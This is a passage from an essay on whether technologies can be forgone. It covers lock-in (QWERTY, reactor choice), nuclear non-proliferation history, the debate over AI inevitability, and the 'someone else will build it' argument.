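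Nuclear weapons also fit the premise fairly well, because states could block every established design by controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium everywhere. But the uninvention argument cannot show that states would do this, because it assumes that everybody has already stopped. MacKenzie and Spinardi expressly leave aside how likely or durable such a halt would be, and their evidence concerns what would happen during it. A government that changed its mind after one year could recall its experienced designers, but after fifty years it would have to train beginners with nobody left to teach them.

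## Can early accidents lock in one technology and exclude another?

The safety bicycle suited both racers and cautious riders, so it owed much of its success to its merits. Other designs may have won mainly because they got ahead early. Economists say a technology is locked in when switching to an alternative has become too costly, even if the alternative is better. If lock-in is common, people who want a different design have a good chance of getting it by acting early enough. It is less clear that lock-in helps people who want to do without a technology altogether.

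### How a small lead grows

Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. Other technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes them more attractive to the next adopter. Engineers learn from machines already in use, and a telephone is more useful when more people have one.

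In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which technology wins under increasing returns. An earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), introduces the idea with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road on the first day, everybody joins it.

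In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete machine. Half the adopters (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses the technology that offers them the higher return at that moment.

Suppose an adopter gets a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8.5 from the other, plus 1 for each person who has already chosen the same technology. The table shows four people, two who prefer each technology, arriving in two different orders.

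| Arrival | Both R adopters come first | Both S adopters come first |
|---|---|---|
| First | R gets 10 from A or 8.5 from B, and takes A | S gets 8.5 from A or 10 from B, and takes B |
| Second | R gets 11 from A or 8.5 from B, and takes A | S gets 8.5 from A or 11 from B, and takes B |
| Third | S gets 10.5 from A or 10 from B, and takes A | R gets 10 from A or 10.5 from B, and takes B |
| Fourth | S gets 11.5 from A or 10 from B, and takes A | R gets 10 from A or 11.5 from B, and takes B |

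The same four people all end up with A in one case and B in the other. Whichever technology first gets two adopters ahead gains every later adopter. Each pair of arrivals has an even chance of deciding which technology wins, so the chance that one has won after ten adopters is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97 per cent.

Lock-in takes much longer when each adoption adds less. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert adapts figures from Arthur in which the payoffs start at 10 and 8 and each adoption adds only 0.1. One technology must then lead by 21 adopters to lock in. Each adopter moves the lead up or down by one at random, and reaching a lead of *n* takes *n*² adopters on average. Lock-in therefore takes an average of 441 adopters, compared with four in the smaller example.

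Arthur also showed that the worse technology can win. In another example, the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves three times as fast. After 90 adoptions, an adopter would get 31 from B but only 19 from A. Yet nobody adopts B, because each person in turn gets more from A.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reply that this depends on nobody acting on what they know. An owner of B who can foresee the payoffs can sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money from later ones. Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology, so his model fits best where a technology has no owner or where nobody can yet tell which one will turn out better. Arthur also pointed out that foresight can make lock-in more likely, since people who expect A to win have another reason to choose it.

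### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes was the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter. On the machine he built in 1867, the metal bars carrying the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production in 1873, then put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

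QWERTY's early lead was small. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and some rival machines had no typebars to jam. Several rivals used a more sensible layout called the Ideal, whose main row had ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

David thinks touch typing decided the contest. It arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change the layout of their keys cheaply, but it was hard for typists to learn a new one. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

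David also made the stronger claim that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it sped up enough to recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. In 1944 the Navy selected only fourteen typists to retrain on the Dvorak keyboard for its study, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*. In a text reposted on Yarchive, Liebowitz and Margolis add that the Dvorak typists were not comparable with the group that trained on QWERTY. The Navy also measured the two groups differently. It took the Dvorak typists' speeds on the first and last days of training, but averaged the QWERTY typists' speeds over the first four days and the last four. A typist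 who gained one word a minute each day over twenty days would show a gain of 19 words a minute by the first method but only 16 by the second. According to Engineer Guy, Lieutenant August Dvorak wrote the Navy's report.

The encyclopaedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a later, more careful study by Earle Strong for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Strong retrained typists on the Dvorak layout, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave them further training alongside QWERTY typists of equal ability and found no advantage for Dvorak.

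Puffert, David's research assistant on the 1985 paper, accepts that the Navy's figures were dubious and that switching would cost more than it was worth. But he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how touch typing made QWERTY the standard. They argued that rival makers could have trained typists themselves, without showing that any did. The economist Neil Kay is more favourable to QWERTY and its foreign variants. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he considers each one an efficient adaptation to its users' needs.

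Early events probably helped make QWERTY the standard keyboard, but it is only modestly worse than Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. Computer users can now change layouts without buying a new machine, but few do, perhaps because relearning is tedious and the gain is small.

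### Submarines and power stations

The choice of nuclear reactors had larger consequences. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow down the neutrons. Other designs use heavy water, or gas and graphite. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argues that light water was considered inferior to other technologies but came to dominate because it was adopted early and developed heavily.

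Early development of light-water reactors was largely for submarines. The US Navy needed a compact reactor, and the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955 with a light-water one. During the Cold War, the American government also wanted to show quickly that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, and adapting the naval design was faster than searching for the most efficient one. After that, engineers had more experience with light-water reactors than with any other type, which made them the rational choice for the next buyer. Cowan thought that other designs might have been better if they had received as much development.

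The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) gives light water more credit, reporting that light-water designs outperformed the others among the Atomic Energy Commission's experimental and demonstration reactors. However, the commission narrowed the choice before any commercial competition, and the Navy had already worked on light water. The trials are good evidence that light water was the best design available at the time, but they don't settle Cowan's question because the other designs were never developed to the same extent.

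Light-water reactors dominate nuclear power, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors looked likely to prevail in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Britain built many of them, and Canada built heavy-water reactors. The preference for light water is still strong. According to Nuclear Engineering International, after talking to customers, the developers of Nuward, a French light-water reactor, decided to redesign it around proven components.

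The choice of reactor design affects how easily countries can make nuclear weapons, as well as the price of electricity. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, so a country that depends on them has a reason to want an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. Many heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, but their operators can change the fuel without shutting down, which makes it easier to obtain plutonium suitable for weapons. A government concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons therefore has reason to care which design dominates, even if it expects nuclear power to spread anyway.

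### Running history eight times

Economists who study keyboards and reactors can observe only one history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories on a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

They ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. A fifth of the participants chose songs without seeing other people's choices. They randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads, so the worlds were eight separate runs from the same starting point.

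The average song had only about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment, so chance would have produced some differences between worlds even without copying. To measure this effect, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the people who had chosen independently into halves, a thousand times, and compared each song's share of downloads between the halves. The shares differed significantly more between worlds than between the halves, and the differences between worlds were even larger in the second experiment, where the website listed songs by popularity. In both experiments, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads in the worlds than among people who chose independently.

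A song's quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by its popularity among people who chose independently, still affected its success. The best songs never did very badly in any world and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In a follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers secretly inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

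Seeing other people's choices changed which songs became hits but hardly changed how many songs people downloaded. In the first experiment, people in the eight worlds downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each, compared with 1.1 for people who chose independently. In the second, the averages were 1.4 and 1.5.

A song is an imperfect stand-in for a technology. These songs were free, and a song didn't become more useful to one person because others had downloaded it. An early lead could have more effect where compatibility matters, as with keyboards, than it did here. But engineers can often test machines against a common standard, which makes it harder for a poor machine to win merely by being popular.

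### When is lock-in a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but they deny that this usually shows that anyone made an avoidable mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
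- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree:** people end up with a worse outcome although somebody knew, or could have found out, that another was better, and there was a feasible way to reach it that was worth the cost.

Only third-degree path dependence involves an error that people could have remedied, since first-degree cases involve no error and in second-degree cases people learned of the better option too late. Liebowitz and Margolis also do not count it as a mistake to keep an existing technology when switching would cost more than it gained. They think third-degree cases are rare, because anyone who knows of a better technology can usually make money by promoting it.

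Their main example is the video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, which held more tape. In the summer of 1977 the American company RCA brought out a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. An early lead evidently does not always last when customers can see that another product suits them better.

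British coal wagons may be a third-degree case. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and regulations protected the wagons' owners. The railways and collieries replaced the wagons only after the government nationalised both industries. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules earlier, so it is uncertain whether the mistake was remediable in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense.

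David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, calls the three degrees of limited use to historians and potentially misleading about policy. They are still useful for thinking about restraint, although the argument that profit will correct known mistakes is weaker when a technology harms people who don't buy it. The owner of a faster keyboard can charge typists for the extra speed, but the owner of a safer reactor cannot easily charge everyone who lives downwind, so the safer design may lose even when everybody knows it is better for society. Governments have more reason to intervene in such a case than in a contest between video recorders.

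### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a government willing to intervene has to know which technology to favour. It may find this out only once change has become expensive, a dilemma Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

In Arthur's model, the cost of change can rise quickly. If B is the safer design in the earlier example but every adopter prefers A, a government could secure B permanently at the start by paying the first adopter a little over 1.5 and the second a little over 0.5, about 2 in total. If it waits until A is 20 adopters ahead, it must pay 22 people in a row to choose B, at a total cost of about 242. Real cases are rarely so regular, but the cost rises for the same reason that Hughes's large systems gain momentum.

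Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows both sides of the dilemma. The engineer George Stephenson took his gauge from a coal tramway near Newcastle where he had worked, and more than half of the world's railways now use it, though many engineers today would prefer a broader one. When choosing a gauge was cheap, builders thought mostly of local traffic and did not foresee how important it would be to connect lines in different regions. Spain chose a different gauge from France, and by the time the disadvantages were clear, conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion.

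Waiting alone does not solve the problem, because people learn about many technologies mainly by using them. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model of Cowan's in which each trial of a technology gives people information about its quality and also improves it, which makes it harder for rivals to catch up. People who choose only for their own benefit will tend to pick whatever looks best now, while a planner who cares about later users has a reason to keep trying the alternatives. This suggests using a delay to run small trials of several designs before anyone builds one on a large scale. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since nobody can foresee every harm.

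Lock-in can also end. According to Puffert, farmers who depend on chemical pesticides find it hard to switch to insects that eat pests, because spray drifting from their neighbours' fields kills the insects. But new pests or resistance to the pesticides have sometimes disrupted the established method. A government that missed the early opportunity may get another when something goes wrong with the dominant technology.

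### Choosing neither

Path dependence gives people who want a safer or less harmful design reason for optimism, because more than one design may be able to win and a few early buyers can strongly influence which one does. For example, the US Navy chose a reactor to power submarines, and that choice helped determine which type of reactor much of the world would use to generate electricity.

It offers much less to people who want nobody to have the capability at all. In Arthur's model, an adopter whose old machine wears out has to take either A or B because he needs one. Arthur was studying which technology people would choose, so he had no reason to include the option of taking neither, and his results cannot show that people would ever take it. The historical cases have the same limitation. The typewriter had fifty-one other inventors, so if Sholes had given up, people would probably have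 typed on a different keyboard. A campaign that stopped only light-water reactors in the 1950s might have led to more gas-cooled ones.

Increasing returns can keep a feasible technology out of use when people already have something else that does the job. Dvorak's keyboard has been available since the 1930s and remains rare. But hardly any QWERTY typists decided to forgo it, and they can all still type. A capability that nothing else provides has no established rival to keep it out, so anyone who wants to prevent it needs another way to stop every version.

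Banning a technology before anyone uses it still has an advantage in that case, because people lose only something they hope for rather than something they already have. But an early ban may block a technology that would have turned out to be safe.

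## Do cases of restraint refute the claim of inevitability?

People who think a feasible technology can be forgone often point to human cloning, since as far as anyone knows nobody has produced a cloned child. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) replies that such cases prove little because the technologies offered too little benefit. The essay, which is the strongest recent statement of hard determinism, argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

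Their evidence includes the familiar list of simultaneous inventions and the parallels between separated civilisations. They add a more recent example: OpenAI trained GPT-4, an AI language model, in 2022, about two years after they estimate enough computing power became available. This shows how quickly companies can build something they are already pursuing. The more original part of the essay deals with technologies that people tried to stop.

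### The test of substitutes and advantage

Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but they argue that a technology is easy to constrain when an alternative works about as well and costs little more. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Human cloning seems to them a genuine counterexample, but it has been feasible for only about one generation, and they think it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage.

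On this test, a case of restraint counts as evidence only if the technology had no close substitute and offered a large, quick economic or military advantage. Barnett and colleagues predict that efforts to prevent the development of such a technology will fail, although people may delay it or regulate its use. They propose nuclear weapons as the "true test". They also think AI meets the conditions, because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work.

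They have a commercial interest in that conclusion. All three founded Mechanize, a San Francisco company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI models and aims eventually to enable the automation of all valuable work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, called the potential market "absurdly large" and put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year. Their essay on inevitability ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reported that Google was in talks with the company about a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. In September, Google completed a deal to acquire the company's talent, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news report.

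In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) calls the essay's doctrine a recruiting tool and argues that people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit for it. Drago has an interest too, as co-founder of a company that builds AI to help individuals compete with automation. The argument is also weak, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about, and they want to hasten it, which gives them a reason to hire. But this means they think people can change when automation arrives, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that technologies will come in roughly the same way "regardless of what choices we make now".

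In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts being called a technological determinist but objects to the comparison with a stream. Much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. A force that pushes in the same direction everywhere need not prevail everywhere within a period that matters to anyone. Keller adds that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was bound to lose both Canada and India, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent.

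### Cases that many people thought inevitable

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas lists more than twenty technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and says that many contemporaries had thought such developments inevitable. Some of his cases have little bearing on whether people can forgo a capability. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a planned national computer network, but other countries built the internet. The American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s, but AI advanced by other routes. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

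The weapons on the list are better evidence. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison an area. These governments knew about the weapons and had large military budgets. But Barnett and colleagues could fairly exclude both cases, because a state with ordinary hydrogen bombs gains little from a 10-gigaton one or from radioactive dust.

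Several better-known cases have similar weaknesses:

- **Human cloning:** many countries ban it, but scientists first cloned monkeys by the method that produced Dolly the sheep only in 2018, and few people want a clone, so both its feasibility and the demand for it are doubtful.
- **Supersonic airliners:** Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and airlines gave it up largely because it cost so much to run.
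- **Peaceful nuclear explosions:** the United States and the Soviet Union tried them for excavation and gas production and had both stopped by 1990, but ordinary explosives and drilling could do much of the same work.
- **Firearms in Japan:** the Tokugawa shogunate restricted guns for about 250 years, but farmers kept many of them, and for most of that time no foreign power threatened the country.

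So these cases, like the failed technologies that Dotson mentions, do not refute Barnett and colleagues' claim about quick, large and irreplaceable advantages.

### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues say that many countries developed nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread. But far fewer did so than the American government expected in the early 1960s. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, feared that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, dates China's first test to 1964 and India's to 1974, and notes that most observers think Israel has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s. That makes six nuclear powers in 1970 and at most seven in 1975, if India counts after a single test.

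Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's warning to a secret memorandum that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a month earlier. McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The other four have never built nuclear weapons.

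McNamara's memorandum also estimated how soon various countries could test a bomb and rated how much they wanted one. The table compares those ratings with what the countries did. It leaves out France, which had already tested a bomb.

| Motivation, as rated in 1963 | Countries | Later built or tested a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| High | China | China |
| Moderate to high | Israel, Egypt | Israel |
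| Moderate | West Germany | None |
| Low or very low, but dependent on China | India, Japan | India |
| Low | Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland | None |
| Very low | Canada | None |
| Unclear | Sweden, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland | None |

Technical ability was a poor predictor of which countries would build a bomb. The memorandum estimated that Canada could test one within one or two years, sooner than any other country in the table except China, and that Sweden could do so within two or three, but neither country did. Motivation was a better predictor, which supports Barnett and colleagues' view that incentives matter. But most of these countries had only a weak incentive to acquire the most powerful weapon ever made, so a technology's power alone does not determine how much a government will want it.

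Later forecasts show the same thing. According to Lavoy, an American intelligence estimate of 1966 named India as the only country likely to start a nuclear weapons programme in the next several years, and Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the likeliest to want one within a decade. All four except Egypt eventually built nuclear weapons. After India's test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had both the potential and the incentive to follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did, according to an essay excerpted by Bunk, a website on American history.

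*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, ten of which acquired weapons they could deliver. Published summaries of the paper differ on whether 16 or 17 countries launched a programme, but either way about four in ten of them never acquired deliverable weapons. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine nuclear-armed states at the start of 2026, with a total of about 12,187 weapons. The tenth country, South Africa, gave up its weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their territory, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

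Some countries that ended up without a nuclear bomb did not choose to forgo it. Lavoy reports that the Soviet Union and China both refused Egypt's requests for nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Such cases show that other governments can sometimes restrain a country, but not that it will forgo the bomb voluntarily.

### Preventing the first bomb and limiting the rest

Determinists can answer that nine nuclear powers are enough to prove their point. Nobody prevented the first bomb, and everyone has had to live with nuclear weapons since 1945. If restraint aims to keep a capability from ever existing, nuclear restraint failed.

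Hardly anyone tried to prevent the first atomic bomb. The United States built it in secret, partly because it feared a German one, and first proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, after using two bombs on Japan. The Manhattan Project is therefore much better evidence of what happens when a powerful government tries hard to build a weapon than of what would have happened if several governments had tried hard to prevent it.

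By contrast, governments did make a serious effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and most countries that could have built them have not. This bears on part of Barnett and colleagues' argument, their prediction that any nation that declines AI will soon fall far behind the rest. Canada, Germany and Japan declined nuclear weapons and are still among the world's richest countries.

A determinist could reply that these three countries had a substitute, because the United States promised to defend them. That is fair, but the American government chose to provide this substitute, partly to discourage its allies from building their own bombs. Kennedy also proposed a shared Atlantic nuclear force for this purpose, according to Lavoy, although the allies never set it up.

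Drago makes a similar point about energy. Wind and solar power were poor substitutes for fossil fuels until governments subsidised them and manufacturers learned to make the equipment cheaply. Whether a technology has a close substitute therefore depends partly on policy, though Barnett and colleagues treat it as a fixed property of the technology.

Some substitutes can only limit how widely a technology spreads. American protection can replace a German bomb only because the United States has nuclear weapons, so such protection could never have rid the world of them. It also works only while allies trust it. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* (2026) quotes SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, as saying that influential people, including some world leaders, are now advocating nuclear weapons.

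### Can the thesis fail?

Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues change their claim halfway through. They first say that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right, but later they make the claim only for technologies with overwhelming advantages. Narrowing a claim in response to counterexamples is reasonable as long as some possible event would still count against the narrower claim. Drago thinks none would, because determinists infer a technology's importance from whether people developed it.

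Barnett and colleagues exclude cloning because a cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up. Anyone can work this out whether or not somebody has produced one, so their reason does not depend on the outcome. Excluding cloning because nobody had done it would be a serious fault, as circular as assuming that every abandoned weapon was unworkable.

The problem with the test is that Barnett and colleagues do not say how large an advantage must be to count as overwhelming, or how long people must hold back before a case counts against inevitability. They consider one generation too short for cloning. Canada has been nearly able to build a bomb for more than sixty years, over two generations, which seems long enough for a weapon that gives an immediate advantage.

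To test the thesis, somebody would have to rate technologies before the outcome was known. McNamara's 1963 memorandum is a rough model, because it rated each country's motivation and historians can compare the ratings with what happened. A forecaster could do the same today for a list of feasible but unbuilt technologies by recording the expected advantage of each, how soon it would come and the best available substitute. If people then left several of the most advantageous technologies unbuilt for fifty years, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

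Few past technologies could have passed the test. Suppose only three have passed it and also faced a serious attempt at prevention, and all three attempts failed. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all three would still fail one time in eight. With so few cases, there can be little evidence for the thesis even if no known case of restraint refutes it.

### Restraint or lack of demand?

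People who favour restraint may credit it when a technology is abandoned, even if hardly anyone wanted the technology, as perhaps with cloning. Determinists may attribute every such case to lack of demand, even when some people wanted the technology and others stopped them.

Often both explanations are partly true, because restraint by some people can reduce demand among others. American officials supported a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere partly because it would make a weapons programme more expensive and less legitimate. Lavoy describes a 1985 intelligence memorandum which found that almost all the changes of the previous decade had increased the drawbacks of developing nuclear weapons or reduced the expected gains. Another drawback is the danger of being attacked. In a comparison across countries, Robison found that this risk rises as a state gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons.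 A government that decides against the bomb because of such drawbacks may therefore be responding to conditions that other governments deliberately created.

The same 1985 memorandum found that the incentives had never been as strong as analysts once thought, so part of the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the actual number of nuclear powers was probably a forecasting error. Kennedy had also forecast what would happen if policy failed, so a low number does not prove him wrong. Nobody can reliably say how much of the gap came from error and how much from successful policy.

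The best evidence of restraint in a single case is a record showing that officials had the means to pursue a technology, believed it would work, and rejected it for reasons other than cost. Maas finds such reasons only "in a few cases", where governments seem to have worried about risks, treaty commitments, their international standing or public pressure. In other cases he finds political instability, rivalry between institutions and diplomatic bargaining. These still count against hard determinism, since each could have gone differently. But they are little help to anyone planning to stop a technology, because nobody can count on them happening in a rival country.

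### Abandoned technologies in the historical record

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint occurs. People remember new weapons, but few learn about the ones that nobody built, and even historians may not hear of some of them.

The effect could be large. Suppose governments seriously consider 100 feasible weapons, build 70 and abandon 30. Historians know about all 70 built weapons but only 6 of the 30 abandoned ones. They would conclude that governments had abandoned about 8 per cent of the weapons they considered (6 out of 76), when the true figure was 30 per cent.

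But a collection like Maas's has the opposite bias, because he was looking for restraint. It can show that restraint happens but not how often, since it does not include a matching list of technologies that people considered and built. Barnett and colleagues' list of failed restrictions likewise cannot show how often restrictions fail. Some of Maas's cases may also turn out to be only delays.

This makes Bleek's count especially useful, because it covers both the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and those that only explored the idea. About a third of the countries that looked into nuclear weapons acquired them. The true rate may be lower, because a brief study that a government dropped is easier to keep secret than an arsenal. But this rate is for countries and cannot be applied to technologies, because the chance that a particular country acquires a weapon is lower than the chance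 that at least one of 31 does.

### When is restraint more likely?

Restraint seems easiest when the technology depends on something scarce and hard to hide, as nuclear weapons do. Barnett and colleagues' other examples of failed restrictions mostly involve things that people could copy from a page, a drawing or a disk. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Catholic monarchies censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and failed to stop the growth of Protestantism, although it made little headway in Spain or Portugal, where the Inquisition also operated.

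A government is also more likely to hold back if the advantage is small, slow or uncertain, or if somebody offers it a substitute. Maas adds three conditions that seem to have helped governments abandon projects on their own: development took a long time and had no profitable uses along the way, a single institution controlled the work, and the public disliked the idea. A company that can sell each intermediate version has a reason to continue even if it doubts that the final one will work.

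These conditions often occur together, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. Nuclear weapons were hard to build, easy to detect and unpopular, and many of the countries that declined them had powerful allies. If one of these conditions had been missing, the number of nuclear powers might have been much closer to Kennedy's forecast.

Maas thinks the conditions for abandoning a project unilaterally are absent or weaker for AI, and that AI also lacks many of the features that made international weapons bans possible. On these points he is closer to Barnett and colleagues than his list of cases might suggest. Several companies compete to develop AI, and they can sell each new model. Maas therefore looks for less direct methods, such as redirecting investment in computer hardware so that some kinds of AI become cheaper to develop than others.

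Drago would rather build a substitute, AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues doubt that this could compete for long. For example, a person with better tools can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. Drago replies that tools for individuals have more customers, so their makers can learn and cut costs faster, as makers of solar panels did. In October 2025 Drago could also point to the poor performance of AI agents, but the agents have improved a great deal since then. Solar power became a close substitute only after decades of subsidy, and Drago accepts that assistive AI would need support before automation reduces what ordinary people can spend on it.

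## Is "someone else will build it anyway" a good reason to build it?

People who think a technology is bound to come often conclude that they may as well build it themselves. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that this was "Probably worth a conversation", and that December the two men helped to found OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the emails, which come from Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

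The argument can be set out in general terms:

1. If this builder holds back, somebody else will build the technology.
2. So holding back would prevent none of the harm.
3. If holding back would prevent none of the harm, the harm gives the builder no reason to hold back.
4. Building the technology would bring the builder some benefit.
5. Therefore the builder should go ahead.

Altman's version also assumes that it matters who builds the technology first. This makes the argument stronger, because it gives even someone who expects no personal benefit a reason to build. But it requires separate evidence that the new builder would do better than the existing one.

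### The arithmetic of replaceability

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given person or organisation did not. The second premise equates high replaceability with complete replaceability. Suppose that a technology would kill 50 people a year for twenty years, 1,000 in all, and that if one company abstains, there is a 90 per cent chance that another builds it. Abstaining then has a 10 per cent chance of preventing all 1,000 deaths, which saves 100 lives on average. If the other company would also take two years longer, abstaining would save 100 lives in the remaining 90 per cent of cases, which adds 90 to the average. Abstaining therefore saves 190 lives on average, nearly a fifth of the total, even though someone else would very probably have built the technology.

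The same calculation applies to benefits. If the technology would also save 2,000 people over the same twenty years, abstaining would mean 380 fewer people saved on average. Replaceability therefore makes one builder's decision less important, but it does not make a harmful technology good. Replaceability matters mainly because a private benefit, such as a salary, may outweigh a tenth or a thousandth of a great public harm, though it could never outweigh all of it.

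How replaceable a builder is depends on who they are. Multiple discovery, in which people independently arrive at the same idea, suggests that many inventors are replaceable. A chemist competing with many others for a post may be almost perfectly replaceable, but a government that pays for the only large programme is not.

A builder can also be confident that somebody else will build a technology without being confident that any particular rival will. If four rivals each have an independent 44 per cent chance of building it, the chance that at least one does is 90 per cent. But each is still more likely to hold back than to build, so all four may be open to persuasion.

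Suppose the first premise is certainly true. Only five companies can build the technology, and each knows that the other four will proceed. Each is right that its own refusal wouldn't stop the technology from being built, but if all five refused, nobody would build it.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a case of this kind in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health and small children, and cannot find a job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that if he refuses, the laboratory will still exist and the post will go to someone without such scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously.

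Utilitarians judge acts by how much well-being they lead to, and Williams thought they would obviously want George to accept. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams called negative responsibility, so it makes no difference in itself whether George or his rival does the research. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and that George would lose his integrity if he came to regard his own moral convictions as merely unpleasant feelings.

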